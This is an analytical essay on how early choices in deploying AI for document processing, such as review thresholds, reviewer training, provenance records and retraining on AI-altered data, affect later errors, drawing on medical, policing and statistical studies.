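Prescribing software offers good evidence that a small setting can have a large effect without creating any lasting commitment. When a doctor orders opioid painkillers, the software often fills in a number of pills, which the doctor can change. Chiu and colleagues (*JAMA Surgery*, 2018) studied a US health system that lowered this default from 30 pills to 12 for patients going home after surgery. The median prescription fell from 30 pills to 20, although nobody had ordered the surgeons to prescribe less.

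That study compared prescriptions before and after a single change, so other efforts to reduce opioid use could have contributed. Montoy and colleagues (2020), in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, addressed this by changing the default at random every four weeks in two California emergency departments. For each tablet added to the default, doctors prescribed 0.19 more tablets on average. Lowering the default from 15 to 5 would therefore reduce the average prescription by about two tablets. The effect is smaller than the surgical study might suggest, but doctors' prescribing changed with the default rather than staying at the first number they had seen.

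This suggests that an early setting can be influential without being lasting. The tablet defaults were easy to change because the emergency departments hadn't hired staff or promised results on the basis of a particular number of tablets, and a doctor who wanted a different number could type it in. Office B could also switch to A's threshold in the software at any time, just as the police software allowed a stricter threshold in 2024, but the change wouldn't help until B had enough reviewers for another 1,000 documents a month.

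## Deciding who reviews the outputs

Even with money for more reviewers, office B would have to decide who they should be and how they should work. "A human checks it" can mean that the reviewer is a new clerk or someone with ten years' experience. She may read the document before seeing the AI's answer or only afterwards. She may check every document below the threshold or just a sample, and she may or may not have the authority to stop the system.

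A reviewer's authority to act on errors is easy to overlook because it makes no difference on an ordinary day. Suppose an employer changes the layout of its payslips, and the AI misreads all 40 that arrive each day. It scores 36 of them above the threshold, so they go through without review, and the reviewer sees only the other four. If she can switch the AI off for that employer, the problem ends on the first day, but if she has to raise it at a weekly meeting, 180 misread payslips may go through first.

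### How many hours review takes

At six minutes a document, office B's 1,000 reviews take 100 hours a month. One reviewer can manage that if she has 120 hours left after leave, meetings and training. If B takes over the work of two neighbouring offices without any new staff, and its volume triples to 30,000 documents, the same 100 hours will cover only 3.3% of them. Reviewing 10% again would take 300 hours, or two and a half reviewers, and reaching office A's 20% would take 600 hours, or five reviewers.

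B now has 1,200 misreadings a month. If the 3.3% of documents with the lowest confidence scores contain a fifth of them, reviewers see 240 and catch 192, so 1,008 get through. If reviewers checked 10% of documents, 816 would get through. To send reviewers only 3.3%, B has to lower its confidence threshold, so the threshold has dropped because volume grew, without anyone weighing the risk to claimants.

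If B's staff spent two minutes on each review instead of six, B could still report every month that it reviews 10% of documents, but the reviewers would probably catch far fewer errors. Funding review by volume, at one hour for every 100 documents that arrive, is better than hiring a fixed number of people, and it is easiest to agree on at the start.

### Who follows wrong advice

Experienced reviewers cost more per hour, and most of the evidence on what their experience adds comes from medical studies of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgment or the evidence should have overruled it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason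 to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did almost equally well when the AI's suggestions were correct. An office that judged its reviewers on ordinary cases would see little reason to pay for experience, because the difference appears only when the AI is wrong.

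The drop would probably be smaller in practice. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, that the AI was simulated and erred far more often than systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the readings. The radiologists also had a suggestion for every mammogram, so the gap between the two columns combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones.

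*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which nine radiologists checked 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels. They read the scans both with and without a commercial AI product, at least four weeks apart. At the places where the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers working alone were certain in 19 of 30 ratings that there was none. With the AI, they were certain in only 7. Very experienced readers were certain in 19 of 30 both times. But the AI also helped the inexperienced readers most, raising the share of real aneurysms they found from 69% to 100%. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* also describes this pattern, in which the same readers have the most to gain from the AI and the most to lose.

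Two radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up an AI finding they doubted, because of possible legal consequences. Another noted that radiologists have to justify themselves to referring doctors when they disagree with the AI. Formal permission to overrule a system may have little effect if reviewers have to defend their decisions only when they disagree with it.

Physicians who work with language models are vulnerable too. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomized trial from 2025, gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose. All had completed 20 hours of training in how to use and question AI. Half could consult unaltered advice from ChatGPT-4o, and the other half advice with deliberate errors in three cases. The first group scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3%, a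 difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. Nobody had to use the advice, but according to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups did. As Sánchez notes, the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped.

More specific training may help more. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a breast-imaging simulation from October 2026, misleading AI output nearly halved the accuracy of early-stage residents on malignant cases. Accuracy stayed about the same for advanced residents who had completed a dedicated rotation in breast imaging. They also had more general experience, so the rotation may not fully explain the difference.

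A reviewer can make the same mistake as an AI without automation bias, because some documents are hard for anyone to read. For example, an AI and a clerk who never saw its answer may both misread a smudged payslip.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026), a trial with real patients, found no sign that physicians deferred to the chatbot. It compared physicians' clinical notes from consultations with and without chatbot support, and a statistical classifier could barely tell them apart. This is reassuring about routine use, but a comparison of all the notes could easily miss deference in the few cases where the chatbot was wrong.

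### Before or after the AI's answer

Reviewers who see an answer before forming their own may be influenced by it, whatever its source. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice impaired physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether they thought it came from an AI or from a human expert. In British breast screening, two people read each mammogram. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* found that the two agreed more often when the first reader was the more experienced one, which suggests that they weren't judging independently, but it found no adverse effect on the service.

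A missing warning can also mislead reviewers. Sánchez describes a study in which ten British screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the readers detected a median of 71% without the AI and 39% with it. Office B should expect something similar when it spot-checks documents above its threshold, since a reviewer who knows that a document scored 0.97 may not check it carefully.

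Reviewers can instead commit to an answer before they see the AI's. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026) used this order for 1,300 assessments of ear images. After seeing the AI's answer, clinicians corrected 384 of their initial errors and abandoned 46 correct diagnoses. In 33 of those 46 cases, the AI's answer had matched their first one, so wrong advice can explain at most 13. No group saw the AI's answer first, so the study can't show how much the order helped.

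Reading first takes longer. If each review took nine minutes instead of six, office B's 1,000 reviews would take 150 hours a month instead of 100. But reviewers could read first for only one document in ten, which would add five hours a month and give the office an ongoing measure of how well they read without help.

How far the medical results apply to office B depends on how easily its reviewers can check an answer. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review from September 2026, reports that people defer to an algorithm more as its output becomes harder to verify. A clerk can check a wage against the payslip in seconds. Judging whether a doctor's letter describes a lasting disability is harder, and closer to the radiologists' task, so B should probably give such letters to its most experienced reviewers.

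### Losing a skill and never acquiring it

A good reviewer might get worse after a few years with the AI. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system to mark suspicious spots on the screen. They compared examinations in the three months before the system was introduced with those in the three months after, counting only days when the AI was off. The 19 doctors, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after.

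The study can't establish that the AI caused the decline. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on January 1, 2022, in the middle of the study. This freed capacity for other patients on the waiting list, and the number of examinations in the study nearly doubled. The centres with the highest detection rates at the start also had the largest falls, which could be partly chance, since unusually high figures tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed per examination.

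In December 2025 the same journal published letters about the study. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that when a tool reliably takes over part of the job, doctors may simply shift their attention to other parts. They considered this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills needed when the AI is absent or wrong, and recommended regular practice with the AI switched off. Budzyń and two co-authors replied that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the matter.

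A Norwegian trial then found no lasting decline in polyp detection. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before the AI was introduced and 27.2% after it was removed. For inexperienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI and was 36.3% afterwards. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no real change between the inexperienced doctors' rates before and after the AI period.

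The two results are compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided performance, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that the loss may be temporary. Their trial doesn't rule out a lasting loss, though, because the margin of error for experienced doctors includes a fall of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the fall among the Polish doctors.

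A three-year Japanese study also found no decline in unaided detection. But *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a published comment on that study, points out that doctors without AI found invasive cancers at more than twice the rate of those with it. It suggests that AI may draw attention to trivial growths at the expense of dangerous ones. If so, an office's reviewers could find more errors overall while missing more of the ones that cost claimants most.

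These studies concern people who already had the skill. In another of the December letters, Levartovsky and Kopylov worried that trainees who work with AI might never develop the visual search habits of the best doctors. According to research cited by Pedersen and colleagues, a trainee needs 325 colonoscopies for adequate detection in male patients and 539 in female patients. People whose skill has faded may regain it after a period of working without the AI, but someone who never had it needs hundreds of cases and a teacher.

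A clerk who joined office B after the AI arrived could read 500 documents unaided in only 50 hours. But at a 4% error rate, the AI would have misread just 20 of them, which isn't much practice at spotting its mistakes. To see 300 misreadings in a random selection, she would have to read 7,500 documents, which would take more than six months of full-time review. If the office has saved its known misreadings, she can practise on 300 of them mixed with 300 correct readings in 60 hours. She also needs an experienced colleague to explain what she missed. Once the last such colleague has left, B can't rebuild the skill from within.

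### A model of skipped checks

Reviewers may also skip checks because it suits them. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, explains how this could go wrong by modifying the equation from Arthur's model of competing technologies. The benefit to one person of delegating to AI without checking is

U(n) = P(n)/C + r × n,

where n is the number of people who delegate, P(n) is the quality of the results, C is the effort involved and r is the gain from doing what others do. The last term is Arthur's. Hila's change is to let quality depend on n. It may rise at first, but beyond some point it falls, because undetected errors spread and people lose the ability to judge the results.

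Hila gives no numbers, and no formula for people who keep checking, so this example uses made-up ones. Ten teams rely on the same case files. When n of them skip their checks, the quality of the files is 10 − 0.8n. Checking takes 2 units of effort, skipping takes 1, and r is 0.1. If every team checks, each gets 10/2, or 5 points. The first team to skip gets 9.2 + 0.1, or 9.3. If all ten skip, quality falls to 2 and each team gets 2 + (10 × 0.1), or 3. A team that went back to checking would raise quality to 2.8 but get only 2.8/2, or 1.4. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each team does better by skipping, whatever the others do, but they all end up worse off than if they had all checked.

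A prisoner's dilemma is a poor model of an early choice that lasts, although Hila calls its outcome "sociotechnical lock-in". In the example, all the teams end up skipping the checks no matter how many did them at first, much as Rasmussen's organizations drift towards the same boundary. Early choices matter more in a second game that Hila describes, in which people in a small group decide whether to disclose their use of AI and record where its outputs came from. Each person does best by matching the others, so a group can keep the standards it starts with, whether high or low.

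The model assumes that people pursue their own advantage with limited information and adjust their habits according to how much they trust the AI, which errors they notice and how much effort checking takes. It also assumes that quality falls once enough people delegate, which is the claim a sceptic would want demonstrated. The paper contains no data or simulation, so it shows how individual gains could persist while collective quality declines, but not that this has happened.

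Hila's remedies are agreement among colleagues and rules imposed from above. Rules should be easier to impose in an office than in society at large, because a manager can change what people gain. In the example, an audit that deducted 5 points from a team for skipping the check would make checking the better choice at every stage.

### The case for lighter review

Reviewers can make results worse, although the arguments so far favour more review. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, tested 50 physicians on written cases. According to Sánchez, those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76% and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Nobody measured why access to the model helped the physicians so little, and much stronger models have appeared since. Medical Economics, a trade magazine, reported in August 2026 on a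 review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of physicians and AI did no better than the AI alone. It also reported that people, especially highly trained experts, tend to override algorithms even after learning that the algorithms are more accurate. In the ear study, clinicians who rejected the AI's answer were right only 31.7% of the time.

Whether office B's reviewers do more good than harm depends on which documents they check. Among the 1,000 with the lowest scores, they correct 128 of 160 errors. They would have to spoil more than 15% of the 840 correct readings to cancel that out, which is unlikely. The 9,000 documents above the threshold contain 240 errors and 8,760 correct readings. If reviewers checked all of these and again caught 80% of the errors, they would fix 192, but spoiling 2.2% of the correct readings would cancel that out. A tired clerk who mistypes one entry in forty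 would introduce more errors than she fixed. Checking everything would also take another 900 hours a month.

If reviewers approve nearly every document after a glance, the office pays for their time, gets little protection and may trust the results more than it should. It would do better to check fewer documents properly.

The Swedish MASAI trial is a good example of evidence that would justify less review. It randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to AI-supported mammogram reading or to the usual reading by two radiologists. Sánchez reports that AI support cut the reading workload by 44% and raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds, a sign of what readers had missed, numbered 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, so the lighter workload did not lead to more missed cancers.

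Office B could run a smaller version for one type of document, such as printed payslips. For three months it would randomly send some to the usual review and some to a lighter one. An experienced clerk who couldn't see the AI's answers would then reread a random sample from each group. The office would compare the two groups on the errors she found, later appeals and late rent payments. If she found no errors in 300 documents from the lighter group, the true error rate there would very probably be below 1%. That result wouldn't apply to handwritten letters, which would need their own trial. Until the results were in, B could lend its spare reviewers to the appeals team instead of letting them go, so that it could call them back by the next morning.

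## Deciding how AI outputs enter the records

Office B has to decide where to put the AI's answer, whether or not a reviewer has checked the document. It could show the answer as a labelled suggestion beside the record and leave the record blank until a clerk fills it in. It could put the answer into a draft that a clerk corrects and signs. Or it could save the answer directly to the case file, unmarked, so that it looks like any other entry.

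Suppose a payslip shows monthly pay of $1,480, the AI reads $1,840, and nobody notices. Six months later the supplier warns that this version of the model swaps digits in one common typeface.

If the office used labelled suggestions, the AI's answer is stored in its own column with a date and a model version. The clerk who accepted it copied $1,840 into the pay field, and the software recorded where the figure came from. Staff can list every pay figure that came from that version and hold the affected payments while they reread those payslips.

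If the clerk signed an AI draft and the office kept the original, staff can compare the two versions and see that she left the AI's figure unchanged. Otherwise, the file holds only her signature, and the error looks like hers. Staff can list everything she signed in those six months, but they can't separate the figures she typed from those she only approved.

Nothing in the file identifies the unmarked entry. The payment system has already used it to calculate the benefit, the renewal form has copied it into next year's claim, and the housing department has received it. The supplier's logs may show that the AI gave the figure as $1,840, but not which of these places still have it.

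Labelled suggestions take more work than automatic entries. If accepting one takes 20 seconds, handling 10,000 documents a month takes about 56 hours, nearly half of one reviewer's time. The office can record provenance without that extra work, because software can add the source and model version to an automatic entry as easily as to a suggestion, with almost no staff time.

### What a later decision can't bring back

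An office can change its vendor or its threshold later, though this takes money or effort. If it hasn't been recording provenance, it can start at any time, but the existing entries will still lack it. After a year, office B has 120,000 such entries. Reviewers could recover the correct figures by rereading the original documents, but at six minutes each this would take 12,000 hours, or more than eight reviewers for a year.

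If the office discarded the model's drafts, it could never learn who wrote the entries, whether its clerks had read the drafts or just signed them, or which model version caused which errors. Running the documents through the old model again would give an approximation at best, and only while the supplier still offered that version. Discarding the drafts is the clearest example of an early choice in this office that no later decision can reverse. The loss stops growing once the office begins to keep drafts, however, and it matters less as old cases close.

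### Draft One

American police departments have already made this choice with Draft One, a product from Axon, which dominates the body camera market. The software uses a variant of ChatGPT to turn the audio, but not the video, from an officer's camera into a draft report. The officer fills in or deletes bracketed gaps, makes corrections and signs a statement that she has reviewed the text. She then pastes it into the department's records system, and the draft disappears when she closes the window.

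The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, investigated Draft One in July 2025 using public records and Axon's manuals. It found no record of which parts of a report the AI wrote and which the officer added. EFF campaigns against AI-written police reports, but its evidence on this point came from Axon. An Axon product manager said at a roundtable that the company doesn't store the original draft "by design", because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. A colleague added that nobody expects officers to save every draft they type in a word processor. EFF replied that a Draft One report, unlike a typed draft, has two authors.

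A department can lose the drafts and still know which reports began with the AI. The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office in Florida requires a line at the bottom of each report disclosing the use of Draft One, so a keyword search found more than 3,000 such reports from a period of about four months. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they couldn't produce such a list. The information may still exist elsewhere, because when the police in Frederick, Colorado, struggled to find their AI-assisted reports, Axon was tracking them internally and exported the data. But neither Palm Beach nor Axon can show what the AI originally wrote once a draft is gone. A department that kept the recording could generate a new draft, but it might not match the old one.

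California has since required police departments to keep the draft, under Senate Bill 524, which Governor Newsom signed on October 10, 2025. According to Gov1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing*, the law requires a written disclosure on every page of an AI-assisted report, and the officer must sign to confirm that the facts are correct. The department must keep the first draft for as long as the final report, and must also keep an audit trail of who used the AI. A summary in AGORA, a database of AI laws, notes that the draft doesn't count as the officer's own statement. This partly addresses Axon's concern, since a defence lawyer should find it harder to claim that an error the officer corrected was her earlier account of events.

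An analysis for the California Legislature defines the first draft as the initial document produced solely by AI. Under that definition, the law may not require a department to keep a second draft, even if the officer generated it from the same recording and worked from it instead of the first.

Before the bill passed, EFF wrote that Draft One, as then designed, couldn't comply with it. Axon can change its software to save drafts, but that won't change what its customers can learn about reports already written under the original design. Prosecutors in King County, Washington, avoided the problem by refusing to accept any police narrative produced with AI.

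Draft One has continued to spread elsewhere. Daily Press' *Police departments weigh using AI to write drafts of officers’ reports* (2026) describes Michigan departments that were using or considering it in October 2026, when many were short of staff. Axon claims Draft One halves the time a report takes. EFF had found mixed results, including agencies that saw no real time savings.

Some errors are easy to catch without a draft. According to the technology blog Techdirt, an AI report writer in Heber City, Utah, produced a report in which an officer turned into a frog. Omissions are harder to catch. Stanley (2026), in *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports*, argues that a company that sells both report-writing AI and other police technology has an interest in how its products appear in the reports, and could train the AI to leave them out or show them in a good light. Stanley presents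 this as an incentive and doesn't claim that it has happened. Without the drafts, an auditor who suspected it would have little to examine, because the officer could just as well have made any omission.

### Notes written by AI in hospitals

Hospitals have much better evidence about errors, because doctors there have compared AI drafts with what happened in the consultation. An AI scribe listens to the consultation and drafts the clinical note, which the doctor edits and signs. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor et al., 2026) reports on 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis, who produced 7,545 notes this way in the summer of 2024 and rated 356 of the drafts. Of the rated drafts, 18% left out something the physician would have included, 11.5% contained invented information and 9.3% misused something that was actually said. One draft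 listed a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's own. About 5% of the rated drafts had an error that could cause serious harm if left uncorrected.

Whether an error in a draft stayed in the note depended on the physician. Physicians changed 9% of the words in the typical draft, but averages for individual physicians ranged from 2% to 69%, and 15% of the notes entered the record unedited. If unedited notes were as likely as the others to contain a serious error, about 60 of the 7,545 notes would have carried one into the record. The real number could be lower, since physicians may leave a draft alone because it is right, or higher, since physicians who don't read their drafts closely leave errors in edited notes too.

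Other studies measure errors differently, so their rates can't be compared directly with these. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites an evaluation of 12,999 sentences, with rates of 1.47% for invented content and 3.45% for omissions. Although 1.47% is far lower than 11.5%, about a quarter of 20-sentence notes would contain an invented statement if such errors were scattered at random. A 2025 study of five AI scribes, described in The Hospitalist, found an average of three errors per case that could do moderate to severe harm. People also make mistakes in notes, so the useful comparison is between AI and human notes. HealthDay's *Lower Quality Scores Seen for AI Versus Human Generated Visit Notes* (2026) reports such a comparison from the US Veterans Health Administration, in which notes from 11 AI scribes scored below those of 18 human note takers on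 all five test cases. However, the test used only five staged consultations, and a doctor at the end of a long shift may write worse notes than someone in a study.

Copying forward, the habit of pasting text from an earlier note into a new one, can turn one error into many. MDLinx's *‘Please, please proofread your AI notes’* relays a patient's complaint that an AI note recorded acute problems as long-standing ones. Other clinicians then copied this into their own notes, which caused trouble when the patient applied for short-term disability leave. That is one unverified account, and the best data show less copying in AI-assisted notes. Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, examined 315,242 notes from 14 emergency departments and found copied text in 9.4% of AI-assisted notes and 18.3% of the others.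 A scribe that drafts each note from the conversation gives the doctor less reason to paste. However, clinicians chose when to use it, so the two sets of patients may have differed. The figures also don't show how often other clinicians copied AI-written sentences into later notes.

Kashiouris and colleagues could make the comparison only because the record system's metadata marked whether each note was AI-assisted. At Davis, the vendor calculated how much of each note the physicians had changed, but because of technical problems it could supply the figure for only 960 notes. As with Axon, the vendor held part of the provenance information.

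Labeling a note as AI-generated is of limited use on its own. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review from October 2026, points out that whether an AI or a person produced something doesn't determine whether it is true. If every note in a hospital carries the same label, the label doesn't help anyone decide which notes to recheck. The model version and the name of the person who checked the note are more helpful, but they can't show what is missing, and omissions were the most common error at Davis. *A prebill control plane for record integrity* describes how AI documentation can drop the words that show how certain a diagnosis is or when a symptom began. Because the shortened sentence still reads well, someone has to go back to the recording to discover the loss, so a hospital that wants to find omissions later must decide early how long to keep the audio.

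### When records decide what the next records contain

Records also shape later records when an organization uses them to decide where to look. Predictive policing software sends patrols to places where police have recorded crime, and the patrols then record more crime there. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analysed this with a version of the Pólya urn, in which drawing a ball of one colour adds another ball of that colour.

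Each ball in the urn represents a recorded incident in one of two areas, with a different colour for each area. Every day an officer goes to one area, with a probability equal to its share of the balls. If she finds a crime there, she records it, which adds a ball of that area's colour. Even when both areas have the same crime rate, patrols do not tend toward an even split. Each area's long-run share is random, with odds that depend on how many balls of each colour the urn held at the start.

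If the two areas' crime rates differ even slightly, say 10% and 11%, all the patrols eventually go to the second area, whatever the records looked like at the start. A runaway feedback loop can therefore be severe without depending on early choices.

The eventual outcome can take a very long time to appear. Suppose each area starts with ten recorded incidents. Ignoring chance, the second area's records grow as the first area's raised to the power of 1.1, so the first area's must grow about a thousandfold before the second has twice as many. That takes roughly 288,000 visits, or nearly 800 years for one officer making one visit a day and eight years for a force making 100. Until then, the early records and early luck strongly influence where the police go.

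Police in Oakland, California, had recorded 609 drug incidents in the busiest area and 7 in another that Ensign and colleagues picked at random. These early records were badly skewed. Following them would send 99% of patrols to the busiest area, while estimates of actual drug use suggested 61%. In simulations that used only the crimes officers discovered themselves, the busiest area ended up with all the patrols.

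The correction discards each discovered incident with a probability equal to the share of patrols sent to that area. If two areas each have a crime rate of 10% and the first gets 900 of 1,000 visits, officers record 90 incidents there and 10 in the second. The system then drops nine in ten of the first group and one in ten of the second, which leaves nine from each. With this correction, the Oakland simulations moved close to 61%. Forecasts from PredPol, a commercial product, had fluctuated wildly from one run to the next, and the correction made them steadier, though still noisy.

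Crimes that residents report don't depend on where patrols go, so Ensign and colleagues discarded only records of crimes that patrols discovered. Including reported crimes weakens the feedback loop even without this correction. In the example with crime rates of 10% and 11%, the second area should get 52.4% of the patrols. If reported and discovered incidents count equally, the paper's formula gives it 53.6% instead of 100%, and the starting records no longer affect the result.

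All this assumes that officers find crime, and residents report it, at the true rate. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that reporting varies by area and by type of crime, and that their solution might fail if the assumption is wrong. The correction also requires a record of whether a patrol or a resident found each incident. A force that didn't record this can't decide which past incidents to discard, and can only start recording it for new ones.

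### Models that learn from altered records

A medical prediction can change what happens to the patient, whereas in the policing example crime stays the same and only the records change. Suppose 40 of every 100 intensive care patients with a certain warning sign would die without early treatment. A model flags these patients, doctors treat them early, and only 10 die. The next model learns from records in which 10% of patients with the sign died, so it greatly underestimates how serious the sign is. If doctors rely on the new model, they may stop treating these patients early.

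In *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues simulated in 2023 how using predictive models in care affects their performance, with data from 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston. They set the models to catch 90% of deaths and measured specificity, the share of survivors whom a model correctly leaves unflagged. Retraining a model once on records that its own use had altered cut specificity by 9% to 39%. Building a new mortality model after doctors had begun using a kidney injury model cut specificity by 8% to 15%. When both models ran at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

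The wide ranges come from assumptions the simulation had to make about how often doctors follow a prediction and how well their treatment works. Vaid and colleagues conclude that hospitals may have to record when a model influenced someone's care. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid recommends doing so promptly. Developers can use this record to exclude patients whose care was influenced or to adjust for their treatment. Otherwise, they can't distinguish a patient who was saved by treatment the model prompted from one who was never in danger.

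This issue has already come up outside simulations, in Scotland's health service, which gives family doctors a score for each patient's risk of emergency admission. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* notes that doctors could see the third version's scores, and might act on them, while developers were preparing the fourth version.

Retraining can still help a model keep up with changes in the world if its own predictions haven't affected the records it learns from. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* reports a simulation on six years of emergency department data in which retraining every six months improved the model's ability to rank patients from 0.875 to 0.893, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The model's predictions probably hadn't affected those records.

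AI-written text creates a shorter loop because the model's output itself becomes the training data. In *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (He, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a model wrote reports on 9,781 chest X-rays, a fresh copy trained on those reports, and so on for four generations. Every generation used the same real images. The share of reports containing "no acute findings" despite a serious abnormality rose from 13% to 40%. In a related experiment with text alone, masses, nodules and fractures disappeared from the sampled reports. Rare findings disappear first because each generation trains on fewer examples of them than the last.

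The experiment's general pattern is more credible than its exact numbers. The setup was deliberately harsh, because each generation learned only from the previous one's output, whereas a real hospital's records would still contain much that people wrote. Several of the models were also old and small by 2026 standards. Some of the results are hard to reconcile. The paper reports that the model's ability to detect collapsed lungs fell to 30%, but also that the model reported a collapsed lung in 95% of all images.

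Mixing in reports written by doctors slowed the decline, and adding more of them slowed it further. Adding more AI-written reports didn't prevent it. This remedy again requires a hospital to know which reports doctors wrote. *Clinical Model Autophagy*, a theoretical paper from 2026, also argues for keeping doctors' reports separate from AI-written ones. A hospital that never labelled its notes can separate them only crudely, by the date it switched the scribe on. Notes from before that date contain none of the scribe's text, but they get older every year and include nothing about new diseases or treatments.

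### When the first model stops mattering

Even with these loops, an organization's first model often leaves no permanent mark on its data or on later models. Perdomo and colleagues showed this in 2020 with a theorem about performative prediction, which is prediction that changes the data it is meant to predict. If the data shift only weakly in response to the model, repeated retraining leads to the same end point whatever the first model was.

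Suppose the benefits office has a model that estimates what share of self-employed claimants make mistakes on their forms. The higher the estimate, the more forms the office checks and the more mistakes it records. Say the recorded share is 4% plus half the estimate, and the office retrains the model each year on the latest year's records.

| | First estimate | After 1 retraining | After 2 | After 3 |
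|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office that starts low | 2% | 5% | 6.5% | 7.25% |
| Office that starts high | 20% | 14% | 11% | 9.5% |

Both offices approach 8%, and the gap between them halves every year. The general condition compares three quantities. The first, ε, is how far the data move when the model changes. The second, β, is how strongly a change in the data alters the direction in which training pushes the model. The third, γ, measures how firmly the training objective favours one best model over its neighbours. After t retrainings, the distance from the end point is at most

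(εβ/γ)^t × the distance at the start.

The factor in brackets bounds the loop gain, so the influence of the starting point fades if ε is smaller than γ/β. In the example, the factor is 0.5. If the recorded share rose by 1.2 points for every one-point rise in the estimate, the gap would instead grow until the office was checking every form.

This seriously limits the claim that early choices last. Two offices could begin with very different models and differ greatly in the first year, yet a few rounds of retraining would nearly erase the difference. Someone who thinks the first model matters for years has to show that the feedback is strong, or that one of the theorem's other conditions fails. But the theorem doesn't guarantee a good result. If 12% of the claimants really make mistakes, both offices will settle on 8%.

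One of those conditions is that the training objective is shaped like a bowl, with a single lowest point, which isn't true of most neural networks. Later work has found weaker conditions that cover some of them. When the objective has several low points, the starting model can again affect where retraining leads. *Approximate Regions of Attraction in Learning with Decision-Dependent Distributions* (2021) shows that each low point can have its own region of attraction, a set of starting models from which retraining leads towards it. The two resting states in the earlier equation also each have their own set of starting points that lead towards them.

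The basic theorem also assumes that the data depend only on the current model, but office records build up, so they also reflect earlier models. If the two offices retrained on everything they had ever recorded, with equal numbers of forms each year, the gap would still be almost 10 points after three retrainings and more than 6 after nine. If they used only the latest year's records, it would be below 0.1 after nine.

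An office that wants to limit its first model's influence on later ones should therefore train them on recent records. It can identify these by date, except where it has copied old entries forward. The renewal form, for example, copied $1,840 into this year's claim under this year's date. Without a record of its source, the figure looks as if it came from a new payslip.

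## How early choices become hard to change, and what keeps them changeable

Wrong entries in the case files can also affect which product an office buys next. Office B's confidence threshold sends 1,000 of its 10,000 monthly documents to reviewers, who correct 128 of the AI's 400 misreadings. The other 272 stay in the files. Suppose a supplier offers B a new document reader that never makes a mistake, and B tests it against a month of its own files. The new reader disagrees with the files 272 times and scores 97.3%. The old reader disagrees only in the 128 cases where a reviewer corrected it and scores 98.7%, so B keeps it.

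The appeals team could prevent this by writing its 150 monthly corrections back into the files as well as paying the claimants. The perfect reader would then score 98.8% and the old one 97.2%. Whether appeals staff can edit a case file probably looks like a minor question of access rights in the first week.

The threshold determines how many documents reviewers see, which affects which errors the office corrects and therefore what the files show about the AI. Nobody checks the documents above B's threshold, so hardly any of them appear to be wrong, and the files seem to support an even lower threshold. When a new model arrives, its scores mean something different, so B has to choose a threshold again, and the most convenient evidence is the same set of files.

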